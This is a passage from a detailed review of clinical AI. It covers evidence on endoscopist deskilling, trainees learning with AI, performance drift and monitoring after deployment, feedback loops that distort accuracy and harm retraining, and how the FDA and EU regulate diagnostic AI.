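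These odds ratios are not adjusted for changes in the patients. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors' patients had a median age of 61, up from 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes should raise detection. An extra five years of age was associated with 18% higher odds of finding a polyp, so adjusting for age alone could lower the ratio from 1.03 to about 0.87. The inexperienced doctors also had well over a year to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. A comparison group that never used AI would have shown how much they would have improved without it.

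### Whether the two studies conflict

The Norwegian study had about a 90% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one (six points) among experienced doctors, and about a 60% chance among inexperienced doctors. Its chance of detecting a three-point fall among experienced doctors was only about one in three. These estimates come from a simple calculation that ignores differences between doctors.

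The results could also reflect a similar effect, because the confidence intervals of the Polish study and the experienced Norwegian group both include odds ratios between 0.76 and 0.89. For doctors who start with a detection rate of 28%, an odds ratio in that range would mean a fall of about two to five percentage points.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and this difference matters more than the sizes of the studies. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom worked on the Polish study, suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A temporary effect would fit a lapse of attention better than a lasting loss of ability.

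The experienced Norwegians did an average of 181 colonoscopies with AI. The Polish doctors did about 39 each in the procedures analysed, although they had also used AI in some that the researchers excluded. If repeated use of AI erodes skill, the Norwegians should have lost more of it than the Polish doctors.

But the experienced Norwegian doctors may have relied little on the software. It did not improve their detection, and some of the 13 doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If they paid little attention to the software, they had little reason to search less carefully because of it.

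The studies also measured different outcomes. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm and depends on doctors' estimates of size. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the detection of adenomas of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If doctors come to rely on the software to find the smallest growths, the Norwegian study would have missed most of the effect, though these growths are also the least likely to be dangerous.

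A third study, from Japan, found no fall in unaided detection at one centre that used AI for some colonoscopies and not others. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that Okumura and colleagues followed more than 4,700 matched procedures over three years. Unaided detection improved among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% and did not change significantly among the rest. Developers of the software were on the research team, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

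Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which some doctors would start with AI and others without it, then swap. Both groups would face the same changes in patients and workload, so the effects of a suspended screening programme could not be mistaken for deskilling.

### Trainees who learn with AI

A trainee who always has AI may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor can lose. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* calls this "never-skilling" and gives the example of junior doctors who see a list of possible diagnoses before working through the case themselves. The Norwegian study gives only limited evidence on this, because even its inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. AI helped these doctors while it was on, but they did not clearly get better at finding polyps without it.

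Most other studies of trainees test how they perform while using AI. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer 25 multiple-choice questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. The students had not yet begun their main clinical placements. Misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not improve it significantly. Students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

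The questions were very hard for these students. Those without explanations got 21% right, about what they would have got by guessing among five options. The trial shows that beginners can be misled on material they do not know, and that they may not realise it. Nobody tested the students later without AI, so the trial does not show whether AI harmed their learning.

Other trials found benefits. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than students without one or the model alone. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that students gained most from AI where their own accuracy was lowest, but did not reliably tell when it was helping or harming them.

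AI can also make trainees more confident without changing their answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing AI output, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. Confidence rose much more often than it fell. No group did a second reading without AI, so some of these changes may come from looking at the same image twice.

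*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study by Xin and colleagues that followed students over time. Students who engaged more with AI later had higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical-thinking scores. This may be because students who already think critically are keener to explore AI. To find out how AI affects learning, researchers would have to train one group with it and another without it, then test both groups without AI some months later.

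### Concern among clinicians and hospital leaders

Surveys show how many people use AI and how many worry about it, but not whether their skills have declined. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites a survey of 438 students in Austria, 80% of whom had used AI for their studies or assignments, and warns against treating such figures as evidence of dependence or impaired reasoning. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells reference software to hospitals, commissioned a survey of 518 US health care providers and administrators. The company's chief medical officer calls deskilling an emerging risk, but this is his opinion.

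Hospital leaders disagree about how much a loss of skill would matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at MetroHealth, recalls fears that surgeons trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that better technology later made opening the abdomen unnecessary in many cases. The comparison suggests that some skills are safe to lose once a tool is reliable enough. However, surgeons usually notice a complication, whereas nothing alerts a doctor to a polyp that both the doctor and the software missed.

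### Proposed safeguards

The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to do a task without AI before they use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. This should ensure that trainees learn the task. But a check before first use cannot detect a later decline in skill, and the experienced Polish endoscopists would all have passed it.

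Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, another US health system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Warm (2025), a physician who writes for medical educators, recommends reserving teaching time for unaided work. For example, a student might write a patient's progress note alone and then compare it with a language model's version. He points out that airlines still train pilots to fly, even though autopilot can land the plane.

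Other proposals change how clinicians use the tool, for example by having them record their own judgement first or justify accepting its advice. VietNamNet notes that no clinical trial has shown that any of these strategies prevents deskilling. Experiments on recording a judgement first have measured accuracy when clinicians use AI, but not whether clinicians keep their skills over the years.

The Polish study is an indirect test of whether regular practice without AI maintains doctors' skills. In the second period, its doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, far more than most hospitals would schedule as practice. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice with feedback might work better, since the doctors in the study did not learn which adenomas they had missed.

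When a tool is useful, patients also miss out on its benefit if doctors practise on them without it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight more of every 100 patients with AI than before it was introduced. Practising on recorded colonoscopies would avoid this problem, but it would train doctors only to recognise polyps, not to steer the camera so that none stay hidden.

Recordings would also make it easier to test individual doctors. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by one doctor before the change and 820 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. None of the Norwegian doctors did more than 325 in any phase. If experts had marked every polyp in the recordings, a hospital could give each doctor equally difficult sets every year and count the misses.

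## Monitoring after deployment

Drift can make a tool less accurate even if its software stays the same. Hospitals look for drift by tracking the tool's inputs, its alerts and patient outcomes. Patient outcomes are the hardest to interpret because clinicians act on the tool's output, which changes the outcomes that would have shown whether the output was right.

### Sources of drift

The most obvious reason a model's performance changes after deployment is that the patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses reported getting too many. COVID-19 may have been triggering alerts in patients who didn't have sepsis. But more than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive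 care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients in real danger.

Changes in treatment and recording also cause drift. If a hospital starts using a better drug for heart failure, a model trained on earlier patients will predict too many readmissions. If doctors start ordering a lactate test for everyone with a fever, the order is no longer a sign that a doctor is worried, and a sepsis model that relies on the order will raise more false alerts. New coding rules, like those introduced in the same month as one English trust's sepsis alert, can change a tool's measured accuracy even if the patients stay the same.

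Changes to imaging equipment can have a large effect on an AI system's results. In a test on three years of stored mammograms from a Scottish screening service, an AI system would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before a software upgrade to the mammography machines, and 24% to 39% after it. The AI system had not changed, and the first radiologist's recall rate stayed between about 3% and 8%. Four machines were upgraded at different times, and the AI system's recall rate for each one jumped when that machine was upgraded, which makes other explanations unlikely. Using a separate threshold for each version of the machine software solved the problem.

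Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 stored mammograms, but when researchers ran it live at 12 NHS sites, they found a shift in the data that required a new threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

Developers also update the AI itself. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen et al., 2026) compared two versions of a commercial system on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The older version gave a high risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. If the score decides how many radiologists read each mammogram, as in MASAI, a service should also check how many healthy women get a high score from the new version before installing it.

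### Early and late signs

A hospital can monitor the tool's inputs, alert rate and override rate from day to day. It can measure the PPV and calibration only once staff know what happened to the patients, which takes hours or days for sepsis, two years for interval cancers and five years for a five-year cancer risk.

| Measure | When it is available | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | The shift may not affect the scores |
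| Alert rate | At once | Sicker patients also trigger more alerts |
| Override rate | At once | Staff may be tired of alerts, or may have stopped checking them |
| PPV | After the outcome | Treatment may prevent the predicted event |
| Calibration | After many outcomes | Treatment may prevent the predicted event |

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care, so that nurses can follow them up first. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in the values of one of the model's inputs, a blood test for lactate dehydrogenase. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how the model was then rerun on past data with and without a correction for the shift. The test seems to have carried too little weight in the model for the shift to matter much, but the same shift in a more important input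 could have changed the scores.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, distinguish covariate shift, a change in patients' characteristics, from concept drift, a change in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. Monitoring the inputs can detect covariate shift, but it would miss the concept drift caused by a new treatment that halves the risk for patients whose blood results look the same as before.

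Either a rise or a fall in the override rate can have more than one explanation. The radiologists who came to reject fewer of the lung clots their tool flagged may have learned that the tool was accurate, or they may have been checking its findings less carefully.

Once outcomes are known, a control chart can help staff tell a real decline from a run of bad luck. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts for automated judges, which are AI systems that grade the output of other clinical AI. The same method works for alerts. Suppose a tool's PPV is normally 20% and the hospital wants to know if it drops to 10%. Each alert changes a running total by the logarithm of how much more likely its result would be at 10% than at 20%:

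False alert: ln(0.90/0.80) = +0.12

True alert: ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69

The total cannot go below zero, and staff investigate when it passes a preset limit. One true alert cancels about six false ones, so the total tends to stay low when one alert in five is true and to climb when only one in ten is. With a limit of 4, the chart would need roughly 100 alerts to detect that drop, or about seven weeks on a ward with two alerts a day. A lower limit would detect the drop sooner but cause more false alarms. A risk-adjusted version allows for how ill the patients are.

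### When the tool changes the outcomes

A falling PPV can be a sign that a tool is working. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate under usual care. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. The records show only 20, so the PPV appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, although the model is unchanged. If another 20 patients deteriorate without being flagged, sensitivity also appears to fall, because the tool identifies 40 of 60 cases (67%) but the records show 20 of 40 (50%). A control chart would raise an alarm over these drops, even though they occurred because treatment prevented 20 deteriorations.

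A tool can appear more accurate after deployment if flagged patients get less care. Suppose it flags 100 patients as likely to die, and 40 of them would die with treatment. Doctors take the flag to mean that treatment is futile and withhold it, and 70 die. The tool's positive predictive value has risen from 40% to 70%, but only because withholding treatment caused 30 more deaths.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a feedback loop could arise with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. If a model puts people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant below that level, they no longer get ECMO, and their survival may get worse. Even if ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's data will not show it.

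van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out mathematically when a harmful model can keep a good AUROC. In their main example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore stops treating the patients who would benefit most, they die sooner, and the model separates the two groups even better than before.

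A change in the AUROC can therefore mean opposite things, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

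The first row covers most alerts, and the last covers the radiotherapy example. The table holds only if the model adds one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals were already treating some patients before they adopted the model, and their mix of patients changes, so they cannot use the table to decide whether a tool is helping.

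van Amsterdam and colleagues also suggest that a tool's benefits could lower its AUROC in studies like the one of the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan. The Michigan analysis that left out patients eligible for alerts makes this unlikely to be the main explanation there.

They also show that, in the same setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it made no difference to outcomes. Either patients got the same treatment as before, or the treatment did not work for those whose care changed. In both invented examples, the model correctly predicted a 40% risk under the old care, but the rates recorded once the model was in use were 20% and 70%. Stable calibration, which a hospital would usually find reassuring, can therefore mean that the tool is not changing outcomes.

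### Retraining on affected data

The usual response to poor accuracy is to recalibrate the model or retrain it on recent patients. In the first example, this would undo the benefit. Patients whose risk is 40% without an alert have a recorded risk of 20%, so recalibration would halve their predicted risk. If the alert threshold is 30%, these patients would no longer trigger alerts, and their rate of deterioration would return to 40%. In the second example, recalibration would raise the predicted risk of death to 70%, giving doctors even more reason to withhold treatment.

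In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated such effects with the records of 130,000 patients from two sources. For one test, they divided a hospital's intensive care records into ten periods and trained a model on the first period to predict death. They then simulated the model's use in the next period by changing the recorded outcome of some correctly flagged patients from death to survival, as if the alert had saved them. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

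When Vaid and colleagues assumed that alerts saved 5% of the correctly flagged patients, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set for 90% sensitivity, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27. This is a large drop for so few saved lives, and much of it may come from another assumption, that staff neglect patients with low scores and 1% of those correctly rated as low risk die as a result.

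As a rough example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model flags 90 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. At a specificity of 0.44, it correctly clears 396 of the 900 who would survive. If alerts then save four or five flagged patients, and about four cleared patients die because they get too little attention, deaths among unflagged patients rise from ten to about 14. To restore 90% sensitivity, the threshold has to drop far enough to flag about four of those 14, which also flags many more survivors.

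The other results fit this explanation. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when alerts saved 5% of correctly flagged patients, and only a little further, to 0.41, when they saved 50%. The simulation is good evidence that retraining can do damage, but the amount of damage may depend heavily on a guess about neglect.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, retraining a model once reduced its specificity by 9% to 39%. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, because acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition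 and can make the other prediction outdated.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients whose scores staff do not see. Suppose the first tool flags 1,000 patients and the hospital withholds 100 of the alerts. About 40 of those 100 patients (40%) deteriorate, compared with 180 of the other 900 (20%). The tool's real PPV is therefore 40%, and the difference between the two rates shows how much the alerts help. With the second tool, 40% of the holdout set would die, compared with 70% of the other flagged patients, which would reveal the harm.

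Of the 100 patients whose alerts are withheld, 20 deteriorate when an alert could have prevented it. Withholding only 25 alerts would reduce this to five, but the margin of error on the PPV would grow from about 10 percentage points to 19. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for finding the size that best balances the accuracy of the updated model against the number of people held out, and demonstrates them on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. A holdout set is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the tool helps. It would be much harder to justify for the ECG alert, which reduced deaths in a trial.

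A hospital can instead keep every alert on and estimate statistically what would have happened without treatment. This works only if the hospital records which patients staff treated because of the alert and can account for how they differed from the others. Leaving treated patients out of the analysis can make the problem worse. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, a PPV of 40%. If staff treat the 60 who look sickest, including 35 of those 40, only five of the remaining 40 patients deteriorate, and the PPV appears to be 12.5%.

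Vaid and colleagues tried retraining the mortality model without treated patients, and also with data on which patients had been treated. Neither method fully restored its specificity. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which would leave the model with less data to learn from.

The hospital should find out why a tool's accuracy changed before recalibrating or retraining it. Recalibration takes little effort and works well when the cause lies outside the tool, as with the mammography machines. A model that no longer ranks patients well needs retraining, which takes more data and should be followed by a new silent trial before staff rely on the retrained model.

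Hospitals also need rules for switching a tool off, such as an alert rate at which a named person must decide whether to pause it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that switching off an automated judge may remove a safeguard, and recommends checking the fallback before the judge is used. The same applies to other tools. A screening service that cut its readings as much as MASAI did would need 79% more readings to return to double reading, and might not have enough radiologists. A ward that loses its sepsis score could go back to NEWS, provided nurses still know how to use it.

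### Recalls and adverse-event reports

National reports can reveal problems that a single hospital would miss. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. Of all the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same route. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

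*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorization. The most common problems reported for the recalled devices concerned how people used them (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10). Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

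Missing studies may not be the cause, however. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, and a scanner that contains AI can have an electrical fault. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of standalone software. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, devices with missing information about clinical studies had a hazard ratio of 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which is weak evidence of a link.

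Adverse-event reports provide even less information about diagnostic AI. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports to the FDA from 2010 to 2023. Nearly two-thirds concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-sugar monitor. Two reports recorded a death, and in both the reporter said the device was not responsible. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional. Nobody knows how often people used each device, so the number of reports does not show which devices are riskier.

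*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for only 36 devices, or 5.2% of its sample. The other devices may be safe, or they may have caused harm that nobody recognised. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons staff do not report problems with medical devices in general, including failing to connect the event with the device and not knowing how to report it.

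When a clinician accepts a wrong output, the software's role is likely to go unnoticed, and the error is unlikely to look like a malfunction. Suppose software gives a mammogram a low risk score, the radiologist agrees, and the woman is diagnosed with cancer 18 months later. The hospital may record a missed cancer, but the radiologist made the final decision, and nobody may look up the old score. Even if someone does, the software did not break down, because some women with a low risk have cancer.

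Babic and colleagues make the same point using the example of a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease that the patient turns out not to have. That one case does not show that the device is wrong. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but a report about any single patient would not reveal that. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without reporting the problem.

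Hospitals have to search for accepted errors to find them. A screening service could check what the software showed on the last mammogram of every woman with an interval cancer. It would need to have stored the score, the threshold and the software version at the time, because a later version might score the same image differently.

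## What regulators and reporting standards require

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a diagnostic tool or risk score, and hospitals decide what to check before they use it. Reporting standards cover only what researchers should include in their papers. Many legal rules rely on a clinician to review the output, so it matters whether anyone must show that this review catches errors.

### Which software the FDA counts as a device

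In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device law, so hospitals can use that software without prior FDA review. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

| To be exempt, the software must | Example that fails |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices | Software that highlights abnormalities on a scan |
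| Display or analyse medical information, such as test results or guidelines | Software that interprets a patient's raw genetic variants |
| Support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it | An insulin dose calculator for patients |
| Let the professional review the basis of its recommendations independently | A ranked list of antidepressants that does not identify the most relevant studies |

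Most of the tools covered so far count as devices under this test. Mammography software fails the first criterion because it analyses images. Software that detects sepsis from the patient's record and raises an alert fails the third and fourth. Software that monitors hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration fails all four. The FDA treats a blood pressure reading from a clinic visit as medical information but repeated hourly readings as a pattern, and acknowledges a continuum between them.

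Whether the FDA regulates prediction software can also depend on the time frame of the prediction. The agency does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the agency intends to oversee.

The guidance is not legally binding, and the FDA does not review every tool that the guidance describes as a device. The FDA first authorised an AI sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024, after hospitals had been using other sepsis models for years.

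The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. It did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The 2022 version had required exempt software to offer more than one option. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, though the software may still legally be a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the change more broadly, saying that software that makes a single recommendation can now qualify for the exemption.

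### Why the clinician's review matters

The fourth criterion assumes that a professional who can check the reasons for a recommendation will rely on their own judgement. The FDA therefore recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how they built and tested it, and how well it worked in different groups of patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. The 2026 revision slightly relaxed these recommendations. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* (2026) explains that a summary of the method is enough if it lets the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation.

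Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA also argues that automation bias increases under time pressure. It made this argument under the third criterion in its 2022 guidance. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) describes the argument's removal from the third criterion as a step back by the agency, but the FDA moved it to the fourth instead of dropping it.

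Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern with a single 2004 paper from an aerospace institute. The citation is weak, but in newer experiments wrong advice made clinicians much less accurate, which supports the FDA's main point. The experiments support its claim about urgency less well. Physicians in the Pakistan trial had 75 minutes for six cases and still did worse with partly wrong advice. Extra time therefore does not reliably protect clinicians, and a slow-moving risk score that escapes FDA review could mislead them too.

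Developers do not usually have to test whether clinicians can spot a bad recommendation. The FDA says only that they may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. A tool can therefore qualify by giving clinicians the right information, even if nobody has measured how they use it.

### What a clearance demands

Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that patients do better with the device than without it.

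A new type of device has no predicate, but if its risk is low or moderate, it can go through De Novo classification. Manufacturers of later devices can use that device as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA says manufacturers of AI devices should test the finished model on independent data, set the criteria for success in advance, and report results by sex, age, race, site and equipment. It also says that whoever determines the correct diagnoses should not see the device's output.

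The draft also asks manufacturers to consider how well the clinician and the device perform together. For software that helps radiologists interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, in which radiologists read scans with and without the software. For tools that predict patients' future health, the methods the FDA suggests include analyses of how well the model ranks patients and how well calibrated it is. A manufacturer could read this as permission to test a risk score without any clinicians. The draft is on the FDA's B-list, the lower-priority group of guidance documents it plans to finalise.

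Few manufacturers have reported prospective evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The public summaries reported prospective studies for 53 (7.7%) and randomised trials for six. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 505. Of these studies, 41 were prospective and 12 randomised.

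Both counts depend on what manufacturers and the FDA made public. Almost half of the summaries in the first study did not state the study design, so the true numbers could be higher. But hospitals cannot weigh undisclosed evidence either.

On 7 January 2026, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The decision-support guidance it reissued three weeks later still lists the withdrawn document among existing policies and links to the version published by an international group of regulators.

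### An AI that diagnoses without a clinician

A manufacturer cannot argue that a clinician will catch a tool's mistakes if the tool works without one. In 2018, the FDA authorised the first such diagnostic tool, IDx-DR, through the De Novo route. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to blood vessels in the eye that can cause blindness. Its output is a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months.

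Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff at the sites, who had no experience of photographing retinas, took the pictures after a short training course. A specialist reading centre made the reference diagnosis from more detailed photographs and scans, without seeing the AI's output.

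| | Target set in advance | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% (81.8 to 91.2) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7) |

The software could produce a result for 96% of the participants whose disease status the reading centre could determine. Both accuracy estimates exceeded their targets, although the confidence interval for sensitivity extended below 85%. About one in eight people with the disease would get a negative result, and their next chance of detection would usually be the repeat test a year later.

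The trial tested the whole process as clinics would use it, including photographs taken by beginners. Few assistive tools have gone through a comparable prospective test, partly because manufacturers and regulators expect a clinician to provide a second check. But the trial measured only accuracy, not how many referred patients went to the specialist or whether fewer patients lost their sight.

### Pre-approved updates and monitoring

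A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new clearance. This requirement discourages manufacturers from retraining a model, even when it has become less accurate. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, notes that such plans can spare companies from filing new applications.

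The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain a sepsis model every year, test each version on data from patients at several hospitals that was not used in training, and release it only if sensitivity and specificity stay above agreed limits. The plan does not cover a version that fails these tests or a change that gives the device a new purpose, such as predicting kidney failure. The current guidance dates from August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*).

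If an approved plan lets a company retrain and test a model on records that the model's alerts have already affected, the retrained model could pass the tests and then stop flagging patients who need help. The plan would therefore have to specify data that the alerts haven't affected, such as a holdout set.

The FDA's rules on monitoring for drift are weaker than its rules on making changes. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and the draft guidance recommends that they also monitor the tool's inputs, its performance and changes in how people use it. But the agency generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) clearance unless the rules for that type of device include one. It can require monitoring for a whole device type through a De Novo classification, or make monitoring a condition of premarket approval.

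The draft also explains why clinicians may not notice when a predictive tool becomes less accurate. The person who sees the prediction is often not the one who later treats the patient, so neither may learn that the prediction was wrong.

### Proposals for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The paper is not policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal guidance could be several steps away. Comments are open until 19 October, and the FDA has already received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

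The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In the examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on a cream for poison ivy is low risk and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, although both only provide information. The FDA does not think that adding "talk to your doctor" would make a recommendation less directive.

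Manufacturers would first test the software on a range of skills, including whether it recognises emergencies and admits uncertainty. They would then confirm the results in one of five ways, in increasing order of rigour:

- Tests on stored patient data
- Silent trials
- Consultations with actors playing patients
- Review of real cases by clinicians
- Prospective studies

Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, and not every device would need a prospective study.

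The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get their devices cleared, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted.

Monitoring is much better at finding a sudden fall in accuracy than at finding errors that clinicians accept. The exchange would therefore make most sense if regulators required manufacturers to have independent experts review random samples of cases, including those where nobody reported a problem. The FDA lists such reviews as one option.

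### Medical device law and the AI Act in Europe

The EU regulates these tools under two laws. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, already applies and requires most software that informs diagnosis or treatment to be approved by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale.

Manufacturers must carry out a clinical evaluation, which for software has three parts. The first is evidence that the output is linked to the disease, such as research showing that a certain pattern of vital signs precedes sepsis. The second is evidence that the software processes its inputs correctly and reliably, and the third is evidence that its output is accurate and clinically useful for the intended patients. Manufacturers can use published studies and data on an equivalent device as well as their own tests, so the law does not always require a new trial. They must keep collecting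 clinical data after the device goes on sale.

The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include medical AI that needs a notified body's approval. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

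A company could try to meet Article 14 of the EU AI Act with an on-screen warning, a clear explanation and an override button. The article sets no minimum share of errors that the human overseer must catch. Its only stricter check, which requires two people to verify a match separately, applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, not to diagnostic systems.

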